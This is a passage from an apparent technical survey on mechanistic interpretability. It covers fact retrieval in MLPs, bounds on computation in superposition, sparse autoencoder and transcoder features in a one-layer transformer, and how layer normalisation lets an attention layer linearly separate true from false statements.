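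A positive margin is enough if the MLP receives exactly the key it stored. In a transformer, however, the MLP receives the output of an attention head, which mixes in other tokens because a softmax never gives a token zero weight. If a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on "France", the other 10 per cent goes to other tokens.

Suppose the MLP's output changes by at most $L$ times as much as its input, and the answer vectors have length 1. If the query is a distance $\varepsilon$ from the stored key, the difference between two answers' scores can fall by at most $2L\varepsilon$. A margin of $\gamma$ therefore protects against noise up to $\gamma/(2L)$, which is almost none when the margin is close to zero.

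To test this, Garcia and colleagues used prompts with one key among irrelevant tokens, followed by a query marker. They trained an attention layer to find the key, froze it, and inserted MLPs with 16 to 256 neurons, each trained separately on 2,048 facts. Once the MLPs were wide enough for the smallest margin to be positive, they gave the correct output for every exact key. The complete transformer reached full accuracy only at larger widths, where the margin was clearly above zero. Longer stretches of irrelevant tokens made the queries noisier.

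In a second experiment, they built the MLP first and trained the attention layer around it. To check that the answers came from the MLP, they then replaced it with one that stored different facts, without further training, and required perfect accuracy on the new set. They tested sets of 64 to 8,192 facts. The older construction needed 15 to 63 times as many parameters as the least-squares one, which needed at most three times as many as a trained MLP. So one transformer layer can retrieve facts from an MLP whose parameter count grows at the optimal rate, as long as the attention noise stays bounded.

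The strict test required an unusual transformer, with no residual connection after attention and the value and output matrices fixed to the identity. When the architecture was more ordinary and the test covered only the training facts, most models stored two to eight times as many facts with the same number of MLP parameters. Garcia and colleagues think the attention weights also stored facts in these models, as the trade-off theorem allows.

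They also used the replacement to edit facts. A one-layer transformer learned who wrote each of 16,384 books, and they assigned new authors to 10 per cent of the books. After they swapped in an MLP with the revised list, the model scored 0.999 on a measure that rewards correct new answers, correct answers to rephrased prompts and unchanged answers elsewhere. The best of three existing editing methods scored 0.550. Swapping the MLP requires the complete list of facts, which nobody has for a model trained on ordinary text.

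The editing experiment gives another example of the margin problem. An MLP trained only to rank the right author first was perfectly accurate by itself but about 90 per cent accurate inside the transformer. The experiment instead used an MLP that had learned to reproduce each author's full vector.

### Computing many features at once

In a fact lookup, the MLP receives one key at a time. More often the stream contains several features, and the MLP has to compute new ones from their combinations. The simplest combination is a logical AND, such as "the text contains 'keep' and the current word is 'in'". One neuron can compute it as

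$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

which is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. But $m$ features have $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, or about 500 billion for a million features.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute all these ANDs with far fewer neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires if at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, we average over all neurons connected to both. If both are active, all these neurons fire. If only one is active, a neuron fires only if it is also connected to some other active feature. This is rare when few features are active and each neuron has few connections, so the average is close to zero.

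The paper says that about $m^{2/3}$ neurons are needed when the inputs are themselves in superposition. By its detailed theorem, a single layer needs only about $\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed number of active features. The $m^{2/3}$ figure applies to deep networks that chain many such steps, where a correction layer has to clean up the errors after each one. For a million features, this means about 1,000 neurons for one layer and about 10,000 for each layer of a deep network.

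The omitted factors are large. For inputs that each have their own axis, the theorem requires only a power of a logarithm, $\log^8 m$, but Shi and colleagues calculate that this is about 25 billion for a million features. In the deep version, the width also grows with the square of the number of active features, so 20 active features add a factor of 400. That raises 10,000 neurons to 4 million, which is more than one neuron per feature.

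The readings must also be accurate. Hänni and colleagues proved that two features can each be linearly separable even though no MLP layer can make their AND separable, because the gap between a feature's presence and absence may be arbitrarily small. They therefore require every reading to be within a fixed error of the true value. As with noisy queries, a feature must be more than barely decodable if a later component has to use it.

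### The cost of computing compared with holding

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how small a network can be if it has to compute any chosen list of $m'$ ANDs. Their lower bound uses the same kind of count as the one for facts. The same $m'$ ANDs can appear in $m'!$ different orders, and each order is a different task for the network. Different tasks need different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least about $m'\log m'$ bits. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits and the network consists of a few $n\times n$ matrices, it needs at least about

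$$m'\log m' \ \text{parameters} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{m'\log m'} \ \text{neurons}.$$

The bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed share of inputs, as long as that share is less than half. The proof then counts only tasks that differ from each other on more than twice that share of inputs, because the same parameters can't compute two such tasks within the allowed error.

They also built a network that comes close to the bound. It gives every output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both inputs of the AND to that set. Each neuron computes the AND, and the network averages the results and removes the remaining noise with a threshold. This works well for inputs that contribute to few outputs. An input that contributes to more than about $m'^{1/4}$ outputs (32 when $m'$ is a million) would interfere with too many channels, so the network uses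 a different code for it.

For a million features, with logarithms to base 2 and all constants ignored, the figures are:

| Task | Formula | Size for $m' = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the features | $\log m'$ dimensions | 20 |
| Compute them: lower bound | $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons | 4,500 |
| | $m'\log m'$ parameters | 20 million |
| Compute them: known construction | $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons | 20,000 |
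| | $m'\log^2 m'$ parameters | 400 million |
| Compute them without superposition | $m'$ neurons | 1 million |

The constants matter most in the first row. Holding a million features takes about 300 dimensions when two of them are active and about 3,100 when 20 are active, according to the earlier guarantee for random directions. The difference in growth between holding and computing features is more reliable than the individual figures. Going from a million features to a trillion doubles the number of dimensions needed to hold them, while the lower bound for computing them rises from 4,500 neurons to 6.3 million.

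Superposition therefore increases the number of features a network can compute much less than the number it can store. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but a network with $n$ neurons per layer can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features chosen in this way. The number of parameters sets this limit, as it does for facts. The one-layer transformer from the start of this report, with $d = 128$ and 512 MLP neurons, has 131,072 MLP weights, which could specify about 10,000 facts or ANDs, again ignoring constants.

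Hänni and colleagues' result seems to break the lower bound, which would require over 4 million neurons for 500 billion ANDs. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute. Adler and Shavit require one architecture that can compute any chosen list of pairs in any order. The construction for all pairs also leaves out the weights that later components need to read a particular AND.

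Both of Adler and Shavit's results have limits when applied to language models. The lower bound covers a family of tasks, so a particular task with a regular structure may need far fewer parameters. Their construction is efficient only if very few features are active, because its size grows by a factor of about $2^k$ for $k$ active features, or about a million for $k = 20$.

### Which constructions training finds

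The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may find other weights. MLPs trained to store facts match the predicted growth and use fewer parameters than any of the constructions. This agreement concerns only how much is stored, and different mechanisms could produce it.

A linear probe for an AND can succeed even on an untrained network. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights makes every AND of two features linearly readable. The readout adds the activations of neurons to which the two features have weights of the same sign, subtracts those of neurons where the signs are opposite, and rescales the result. To find out whether training taught the MLP to compute an AND, researchers therefore have to examine the weights or intervene on the activations.

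*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) examined the weights of small MLPs trained on logical formulas, such as several ANDs joined by OR. The signs of the weights showed output channels much like those in the theory. Inputs to the same AND had positive weights to the same set of neurons far more often than by chance, and this pattern emerged gradually during training. As the formulas grew, the channels no longer fitted into the available neurons, accuracy broke down, and the networks did not appear to have another method.

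Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a different solution when training networks with 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron was connected to every input, rather than to a few, with one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their two weights. Adding the outputs of neurons whose two weights are equal and subtracting the outputs of those whose weights differ, with suitable scaling for each group, gives approximately the AND.

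Newgas argues that this dense solution has lower error than the sparse one at these sizes. The theory's formula for the share of connections is consistent with this. It gives 67 per cent for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, so the construction becomes sparse only in much larger networks. With ten or more active inputs, training increasingly found poorer solutions, such as adding the two inputs together.

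A third line of work tests whether a network with 50 neurons can learn to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. A 2025 model by Braun and colleagues seemed to do so, because its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced this gain to an unintended linear term in the target, which arose because the residual connection mixed the inputs slightly. The gain disappeared when the term was removed.

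*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalises large errors, such as those from ignoring an input, more heavily. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of one half, compared with four under squared error. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

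The resulting network gives each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. To check that the codes identify the inputs, the researchers moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's code. The network's highest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. Its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of the inputs. Among these studies, this is the clearest example of a trained network computing in superposition, and its codes resemble the random sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues. But its outputs are only about 81 per cent of the correct values, and language models train on neither of these losses.

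The evidence for computation in superposition in large language models is indirect. The deep construction needs layers that correct small errors, so if a model works this way, small changes to an activation vector should have little effect. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment that found this in GPT-2 Small, which they consider weak evidence. Borobia and colleagues cite a 2026 study that perturbed large models and found signs of error correction for individual features. Error correction is compatible with computation in superposition, but a network could also need it for other reasons.

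## Which features are found in a trained one-layer transformer?

Researchers choose the features in toy models and theoretical constructions, but they have to find them in a model trained on ordinary text. The fullest attempt to do this for a one-layer transformer is still the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues. Later researchers have improved its autoencoder but still follow its method.

Bricken and colleagues trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text and code. This is a lot for such a small model, but they hoped long training would produce cleaner features. They chose a single layer because a one-layer model's logits depend almost linearly on the MLP's activations, so they could calculate a feature's effect on every possible next token from the weights.

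### The sparse autoencoder

Let $h$ be the list of 512 neuron activations at one token. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\,z + b_d ,$$

where $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. Each $z_i$ is the value of one learned feature. Row $i$ of $W_e$ is its probe direction, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is its representation direction. Training minimises the average, over 8 billion activation vectors, of

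$$\frac1{512}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most features to zero. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the columns to match.

The penalty also distorts the values. If a single feature is active with strength $t$, the loss is lowest when $z_i$ is $256\lambda$ below $t$. With $\lambda = 0.004$, the setting for the largest dictionary, $z_i$ is about 1 too low. One remedy, called TopK, is to drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values at each token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes this and several other remedies.

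Bricken and colleagues used an autoencoder whose encoder is a matrix followed by a ReLU, much like the MLP. They avoided more powerful methods of sparse recovery because these might find features that the transformer itself cannot use. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and examined one with 4,096 most closely.

### A feature for Arabic script

Tokens in Arabic script make up 81 per cent of the tokens on which one feature fires, but only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Their share rises from 25 per cent when the feature is barely active to 98 per cent when its value exceeds 5.

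The feature's value has a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic test for Arabic script across 40 million tokens, but the feature misses some Arabic text. It often fails to fire on the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature fires instead. When the tokeniser splits a character into two tokens, the original feature fires only on the last one, and a third feature fires on the first.

To test whether the model uses the feature, Bricken and colleagues subtracted $z_i a_i$ from the neuron activations and ran the rest of the network. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. They subtracted only this feature's contribution, so the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct was unchanged and could not affect the comparison. When they fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the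 model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, the model produced Arabic script. The autoencoder's training did not use the model's outputs, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses this direction.

No single neuron corresponds to the feature. Its direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest by magnitude are negative. The neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. These languages can share a neuron with little interference because a text is rarely in two of them at once.

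A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, has a very similar feature. The two features' activations have a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between their effects on the logits is only 0.23. Both raise the logits of Arabic tokens, but they also have small, apparently random effects on the rest of the vocabulary, which lower the correlation. Bricken and colleagues interpret these random effects as interference from other features that use the same neurons.

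### The typical feature

Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically. For a fairer sample, one of them rated 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The scale ran from 0 to 14 and covered weak activations as well as strong ones. The median feature scored 12, which meant that the rater had a confident, specific explanation that also fitted the feature's effect on the logits. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The sample excluded the 460 features, out of 4,096, that never or almost never fired.

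Many of the features represent a context, such as DNA sequences, or a particular token in a context. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features for the word "the", including separate ones for "the" in machine learning text and in physics text. The physics one can raise the logits of exactly the nouns that follow "the" in physics. If the model had one feature for "the" and another for physics, it could only add their effects, which would raise every token that follows "the" and every token common in physics.

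But the autoencoder may also create such combinations. If two features at right angles are both active with value 1, representing them separately adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty, while using a single direction for the pair adds only $\sqrt2\,\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues think that the model does represent some of these combinations, but their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

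When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss rose by 21 per cent of the amount it rises when all the activations are set to zero. The 4,096 features therefore preserve 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution, and the largest dictionary preserves 94.5 per cent. These figures measure how much function is preserved, including by features that nobody can explain, so the share of the MLP that people understand is smaller.

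As a control, they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. The autoencoder learned many features for single tokens, but its other features made little sense. So the structure in the trained model's features does not come from the text alone.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, to prevent superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with the one-neuron example described earlier, in which firing in two contexts gives a lower loss than firing in one. They concluded that no change of architecture would make every neuron in a language model monosemantic, and turned to autoencoders, which avoid this particular problem because they minimise squared error.

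Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on models with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes make one neuron respond slightly more strongly than the others to two features, and a penalty that favours sparse activations then preserves this. A neuron with several meanings is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Finding more accurately readable features than dimensions would be stronger evidence.

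### Is there one correct dictionary?

Which features are found depends on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. A related problem is absorption, in which a specialised feature fires in place of a general one, so the general feature doesn't fire on some inputs that have its property.

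The features also depend on chance. According to work cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), only about 30 per cent of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from another random start.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues argue that such variation is compatible with a single underlying set of features. Their uniqueness theorem concerns dictionaries that fit every text exactly. A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to do so. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features beyond the $m$ most frequent. A nearly optimal dictionary of size $m$ then contains a close match for every feature with

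$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The theorem assumes that no two features always occur together and that the autoencoder allows the right number of active features.

If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, $T(m)$ is proportional to $1/m$, and the theorem covers only about the $\sqrt m$ most frequent features, up to a constant. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, that is on the order of 64, far fewer than the roughly 70 per cent that persisted in the experiments described earlier. Peng and colleagues also found that dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components.

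The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues observed this for strings that begin with "a". In medium-sized dictionaries, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over most of these cases, but in the largest ones the general feature recovered. This loss did not occur when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features per text as the largest had. Splitting may therefore result largely from allowing too few active features. If the theory is right, a large enough dictionary for the one-layer transformer should contain a general base64 feature alongside the specialised ones.

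### Curves and surfaces

The theory of atomic features assumes that each feature is a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) challenged this assumption, and later work has found models that represent continuous concepts, such as dates and places, as curves and surfaces.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, examined how Llama 2-7b represents the release dates of some 29,500 songs, films and books. An ordinary probe would predict the year $t$ itself. Modell's method also learns which functions $f_k(t)$ of the year a linear probe can predict well. It then fits a representation direction $u_k$ for each function, which gives the curve

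$$\phi(t)=\sum_k u_k\,f_k(t).$$

Linear readings can approximately separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s along this curve. Modell could also shift the release year the model gave for a work by adding vectors that follow the curve. Superposition still applies, because the curve is added to the vectors for everything else in the text.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. A small group of features can span the space that contains the whole curve, or many features can each cover a short stretch of it. In practice, they found an inefficient mixture of the two.

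A circle shows why this matters for splitting. If a dictionary covers a circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, the worst error is $\sin 22.5° \approx 0.38$ with eight directions and 0.05 with 64. Larger dictionaries keep improving the fit by cutting the circle into smaller pieces, and no number of pieces is correct. If two directions may be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart describe the circle exactly, but so does any rotation of them. The uniqueness theorem does not apply here because it requires small groups of directions to be linearly independent, and three directions in a plane never are.

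Bhalla and colleagues think that curves explain much of the instability between training runs. They also think steering with a single feature often works poorly because it pushes the activation vector off the curve. The persistent features found by Peng and colleagues suggest that lines describe many concepts well. It is not known how many concepts need a curve or surface instead.

### Dictionaries against simpler methods

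If a dictionary isolates the concepts a model uses, it should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 dictionary features that differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them. They added these probes to five standard methods, chose the best method for each task on validation data and measured its AUC on new examples.

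Adding the dictionary probes slightly lowered the average AUC. The dictionary probes did no better with few training examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression on the original activations, they also did worse when some labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts. Other studies had reported gains, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the strength of the competing method matters. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, combining features across tokens seemed to give dictionary probes an advantage, but it shrank once the ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

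Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more basic doubt about whether sparse autoencoders recover the true features. They generated activation vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some features far more frequent than others. Four autoencoder designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so fitting 3,200 features into 100 dimensions did not in itself make recovery impossible.

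They also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of targeted editing, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. One of the restrictions lets each representation direction move until its cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8, so up to 36 per cent of its squared length can be new. In a space of thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly orthogonal, this leaves considerable room for learning. The results therefore show that the usual scores are poor evidence of correct features, but not that trained dictionaries are arbitrary.

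After such negative results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the failures concern concepts that researchers specify in advance. A reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the original activations, so training a probe on it with labelled examples offers little benefit. They argue that dictionaries are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as which properties of a headline predict how many readers click on it. In the one-layer model, the feature for base64 strings that encode text is an example of such a discovery.

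Researchers can measure whether a statement is true by fitting a probe directly to labelled examples. They can still use a dictionary to form hypotheses about what else the probe might be responding to, but each hypothesis needs its own test.

### Transcoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the neuron activations at one point, but not how the MLP computes them. To learn how a feature before the MLP affects one after it, researchers have to trace the effect through hundreds of neurons, each with its own threshold. The result applies only to the input they examined, because another input would put different neurons above their thresholds.

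Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the MLP instead. A transcoder is a wider MLP whose neurons are rarely active:

$$\text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

It receives the MLP's input $x$, and training penalises both the difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and the MLP's real output and the sum of the feature values. Each transcoder feature has a probe direction $b_i$ in the MLP's input and a representation direction $a_i$ in its output. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer is

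$$z_i(x)\,\langle a_i,b_j\rangle .$$

Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the input. The inner product is a fixed property of the weights, so researchers can examine the connection once for all inputs.

In a one-layer transformer, the same approach covers the complete path from input to output. The current token's direct contribution to feature $i$ is $\langle b_i, W_E e_t\rangle$, which we can calculate for every token in the vocabulary. For a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish surnames. An earlier token contributes $A_{ts}\langle b_i, W_OW_VW_E e_s\rangle$ through a head, and only the attention share $A_{ts}$ depends on the rest of the text. The feature's effect on every logit is $W_U a_i$. The formula for the logits then becomes a sum over features, which are easier to interpret than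 the polysemantic neurons they replace.

This gain did not reduce interpretability. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

However, a transcoder may reproduce the MLP's output by a different computation, and its errors leave gaps in the circuit. Shi and colleagues report on an 18-layer model in which each transcoder feature could write to all later layers. Of the paths from input to output, weighted by strength, 61 per cent ran entirely through features and the other 39 per cent passed through reconstruction errors. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37 per cent ran entirely through features. In a related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the method gave them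 a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

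## How can one attention layer tell a true statement from a false one?

The truth of a statement depends on how its tokens combine. "Paris" correctly completes "the capital of France is" but not "the capital of Italy is", so a model has to compare the answer in the text with the answer it has stored. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model small enough to trace this comparison through its weights. It has one attention head and a normalisation step, but no MLP. In this setting, a statement is true if its answer is the one usually paired with its subject in the training data.

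### The four-token task

Each training example is a sequence $x\;y\;x'\;y'$ of a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer. Each subject token stands for a whole phrase, such as "the capital of France". There are $N$ subjects and $N$ answers, and $g(x)$ is the correct answer for subject $x$. No two subjects share a correct answer.

With probability $\rho$, both answers in an example are correct, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Otherwise both are random, as in "France Rome Italy Madrid". A random answer is still correct with probability $1/N$. The first pair helps predict the last token, because if the first answer is wrong, the second is random too.

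For the mathematical analysis, every token and position has its own axis, so nothing is in superposition. The vector $e_z$ represents token $z$ in the input, $p_t$ represents position $t$, and the coordinate along $u_z$ becomes the score of $z$ as the next token. This takes $4N+3$ dimensions. The head divides its attention equally among all tokens so far. If $W$ is its combined value-output matrix, the vector at position $t$ before normalisation is

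$$v_t = e_{z_t} + p_t + \frac1t\sum_{s\le t} W\,(e_{z_s}+p_s).$$

Normalisation divides $v_t$ by its length. The model then multiplies the scores by $\sqrt d$ and applies a softmax.

Training changes only $W$. In a model with 20 subjects and $\rho = 0.8$, Ravfogel and colleagues found that $W$ came to have approximately this structure:

$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y ,$$

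where all four coefficients are positive and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs. The term with $\beta_1$ is an associative memory: "France" raises the score of "Paris". The matrix also subtracts "France" itself. For "Paris" it does the reverse, adding "France" and lowering the score of "Paris". The position vectors contribute a separate term that raises the scores of all answers and lowers those of all subjects, or the other way round. Its strength at position $t$ is $\gamma_t$.

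### Cancellation

A later token that attends to both members of the first pair receives a multiple of

$$W(e_x+e_y) = \big(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\big) + \big(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\big) .$$

If the statement is true, the two terms in each bracket lie on the same axis with opposite signs. With equal coefficients, everything cancels. For "France Rome", the four terms are plus "Italy", minus "France", plus the score of "Paris" and minus the score of "Rome". They lie on four different axes, so none of them cancels. The squared length of the sum is larger for a false pair than for a true one by

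$$2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2 .$$

Truth therefore first appears as a shorter vector.

Take the vector at the answer token, set $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=\beta_1=\beta_2=1$, and let the position terms cancel ($\gamma_1=\gamma_2$). The head averages over two tokens, which puts a factor of one half in front of the four terms:

$$v_{\text{true}} = e_y + p_2, \qquad v_{\text{false}} = e_y + p_2 + \tfrac12\big(-e_x + e_{g^{-1}(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y\big).$$

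The squared lengths are 2 and $2 + 4\cdot\tfrac14 = 3$. Before normalisation, the coordinate along $p_2$ is 1 in both cases. After normalisation it is

$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\approx 0.71 \ \text{ for a true pair and } \ \frac1{\sqrt3}\approx 0.58 \ \text{ for a false one.}$$

These values are the same for every subject and answer, so one threshold at 0.64 separates all true statements from all false ones, with a margin of 0.065 on either side.

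Theorem 2 of Ravfogel and colleagues gives a margin of 0.149 for this case. Their proof uses a squared length of 6 for the false vector, which would be correct if the head added the two tokens' contributions, but their model averages them, so the value should be 3. This does not affect the theorem's main claim that true and false pairs are linearly separable after normalisation whenever $\alpha_1\alpha_2+\beta_1\beta_2$ is not zero. Larger coefficients widen the gap. If all four are 3, the reading is 0.30 for a false pair and still 0.71 for a true pair.

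The probe direction here is $p_2$, the vector that marks the second position. The representation direction is the mean normalised vector of true pairs minus that of false pairs. The four leftover terms average out, and the difference is 0.13 times the sum of $p_2$ and the average answer embedding. The average embedding has length $1/\sqrt N$, so for large $N$ the representation direction is also close to $p_2$. The truth direction in this model is therefore almost the same as a direction that carried no information about truth before normalisation.

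Any other contribution to the vector's length narrows the gap. For instance, a subject always follows the first answer, so training can lower the loss by making $\gamma_2$ larger than $\gamma_1$, which favours subjects at that point. If the two differ by 1 and there are 20 subjects, the position terms add 10 to both squared lengths. The readings become 0.289 and 0.277, which a single threshold can only just separate.

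### Why nothing linear works before normalisation

Before normalisation, the vector at the answer token is the sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the answer. Compare two true statements, "France Paris" and "Italy Rome", with the two false ones we get by swapping their answers. Both sets contain the same subjects and the same answers, so

$$v(\text{France, Paris}) + v(\text{Italy, Rome}) = v(\text{France, Rome}) + v(\text{Italy, Paris}).$$

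For any probe direction $b$, the average reading of the two true statements therefore equals the average reading of the two false ones, so no threshold can have both true statements above it and both false ones below. The same argument works for all $N$ facts. If we give each subject the answer of the next subject on the list, the mean of the $N$ false vectors equals the mean of the $N$ true ones. We never used the structure of $W$, so the result holds for every value matrix.

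True and false statements differ in how far their vectors spread. In the worked example, each false vector is a distance of 1 from the true vector with the same answer, in a direction that depends on the pair. The true statements are like a point on a flat sheet, and the false ones are like a ring around it. No straight line on the sheet separates the point from the ring. But if the sheet lies one unit above the origin and we pull every point straight towards the origin until it reaches a sphere of radius 1, the centre ends up at the top of the sphere and the ring lower down, so a horizontal cut separates them. The height of the sheet corresponds to the constant coordinate along $p_2$. Normalisation gives every vector the same length, but it also divides this constant by the vector's original length, so later components can still recover that length from it.

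The proof assumes that attention is fixed. If attention depends on the tokens, the layer could also detect a match without normalisation. The answer token "Paris" could attend strongly to "France" and weakly to every other subject, so the share of attention on the subject would show whether the two match.

At the second subject, a single softmax head cannot do this. Its unnormalised weight $E_s$ on each token $s$ depends only on $x'$ and that token, so it cannot depend on whether $x$ and $y$ match. If $r$ is the residual vector at $x'$ and $w_s$ is what the head copies from token $s$, a reading along $b$ exceeds a threshold $c$ exactly when

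$$\sum_s E_s\big(\langle b,\, r + w_s\rangle - c\big) > 0 .$$

The sum has one term for $x$ and another for $y$, so swapping answers again leaves the total over the two statements unchanged. Without normalisation, no linear reading at the second subject can separate true from false, whatever attention pattern the head learns.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained models whose embeddings and attention pattern could change during training, with 512 subjects, 512 answers and 256 dimensions. At the second subject, the head learned to average approximately over $x$ and $y$. A linear classifier did no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones using the vector before normalisation, but succeeded using the vector after it. At the end of training, the average AUC was 0.91 at the second subject but only 0.57 at the first answer. Representing truth at the first answer would do little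 to help the model predict the next token, which is a random subject whether the statement is true or not.

*Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) gives another case in which normalisation matters. According to the paper, most theory of how transformers learn algorithms leaves normalisation out. The power method finds the main direction of a dataset by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling the result. A single-layer transformer with normalisation can learn this method from examples of the individual steps.

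Large models may not need normalisation to represent truth, because an MLP is also non-linear and several heads together can overcome the limits of a single head. Ravfogel and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 32 layers, and found no evidence that normalisation itself made truth linearly readable. The signal became clearer gradually over many layers.

### Cancellation with other embeddings

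Real embeddings do not give every token its own axis, so Ravfogel and colleagues tested a more realistic case by giving 32 subjects and their answers fixed random embeddings in 512 dimensions. They calculated how strongly the head's output for each token pointed towards each of the other tokens. The result had much the same pattern of positive and negative blocks as the model with separate axes.

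When training could also change the embeddings, part of the pattern disappeared from the value matrix, and results varied more between runs. In one such model, which started from separate axes, the cancellation had moved into the embeddings:

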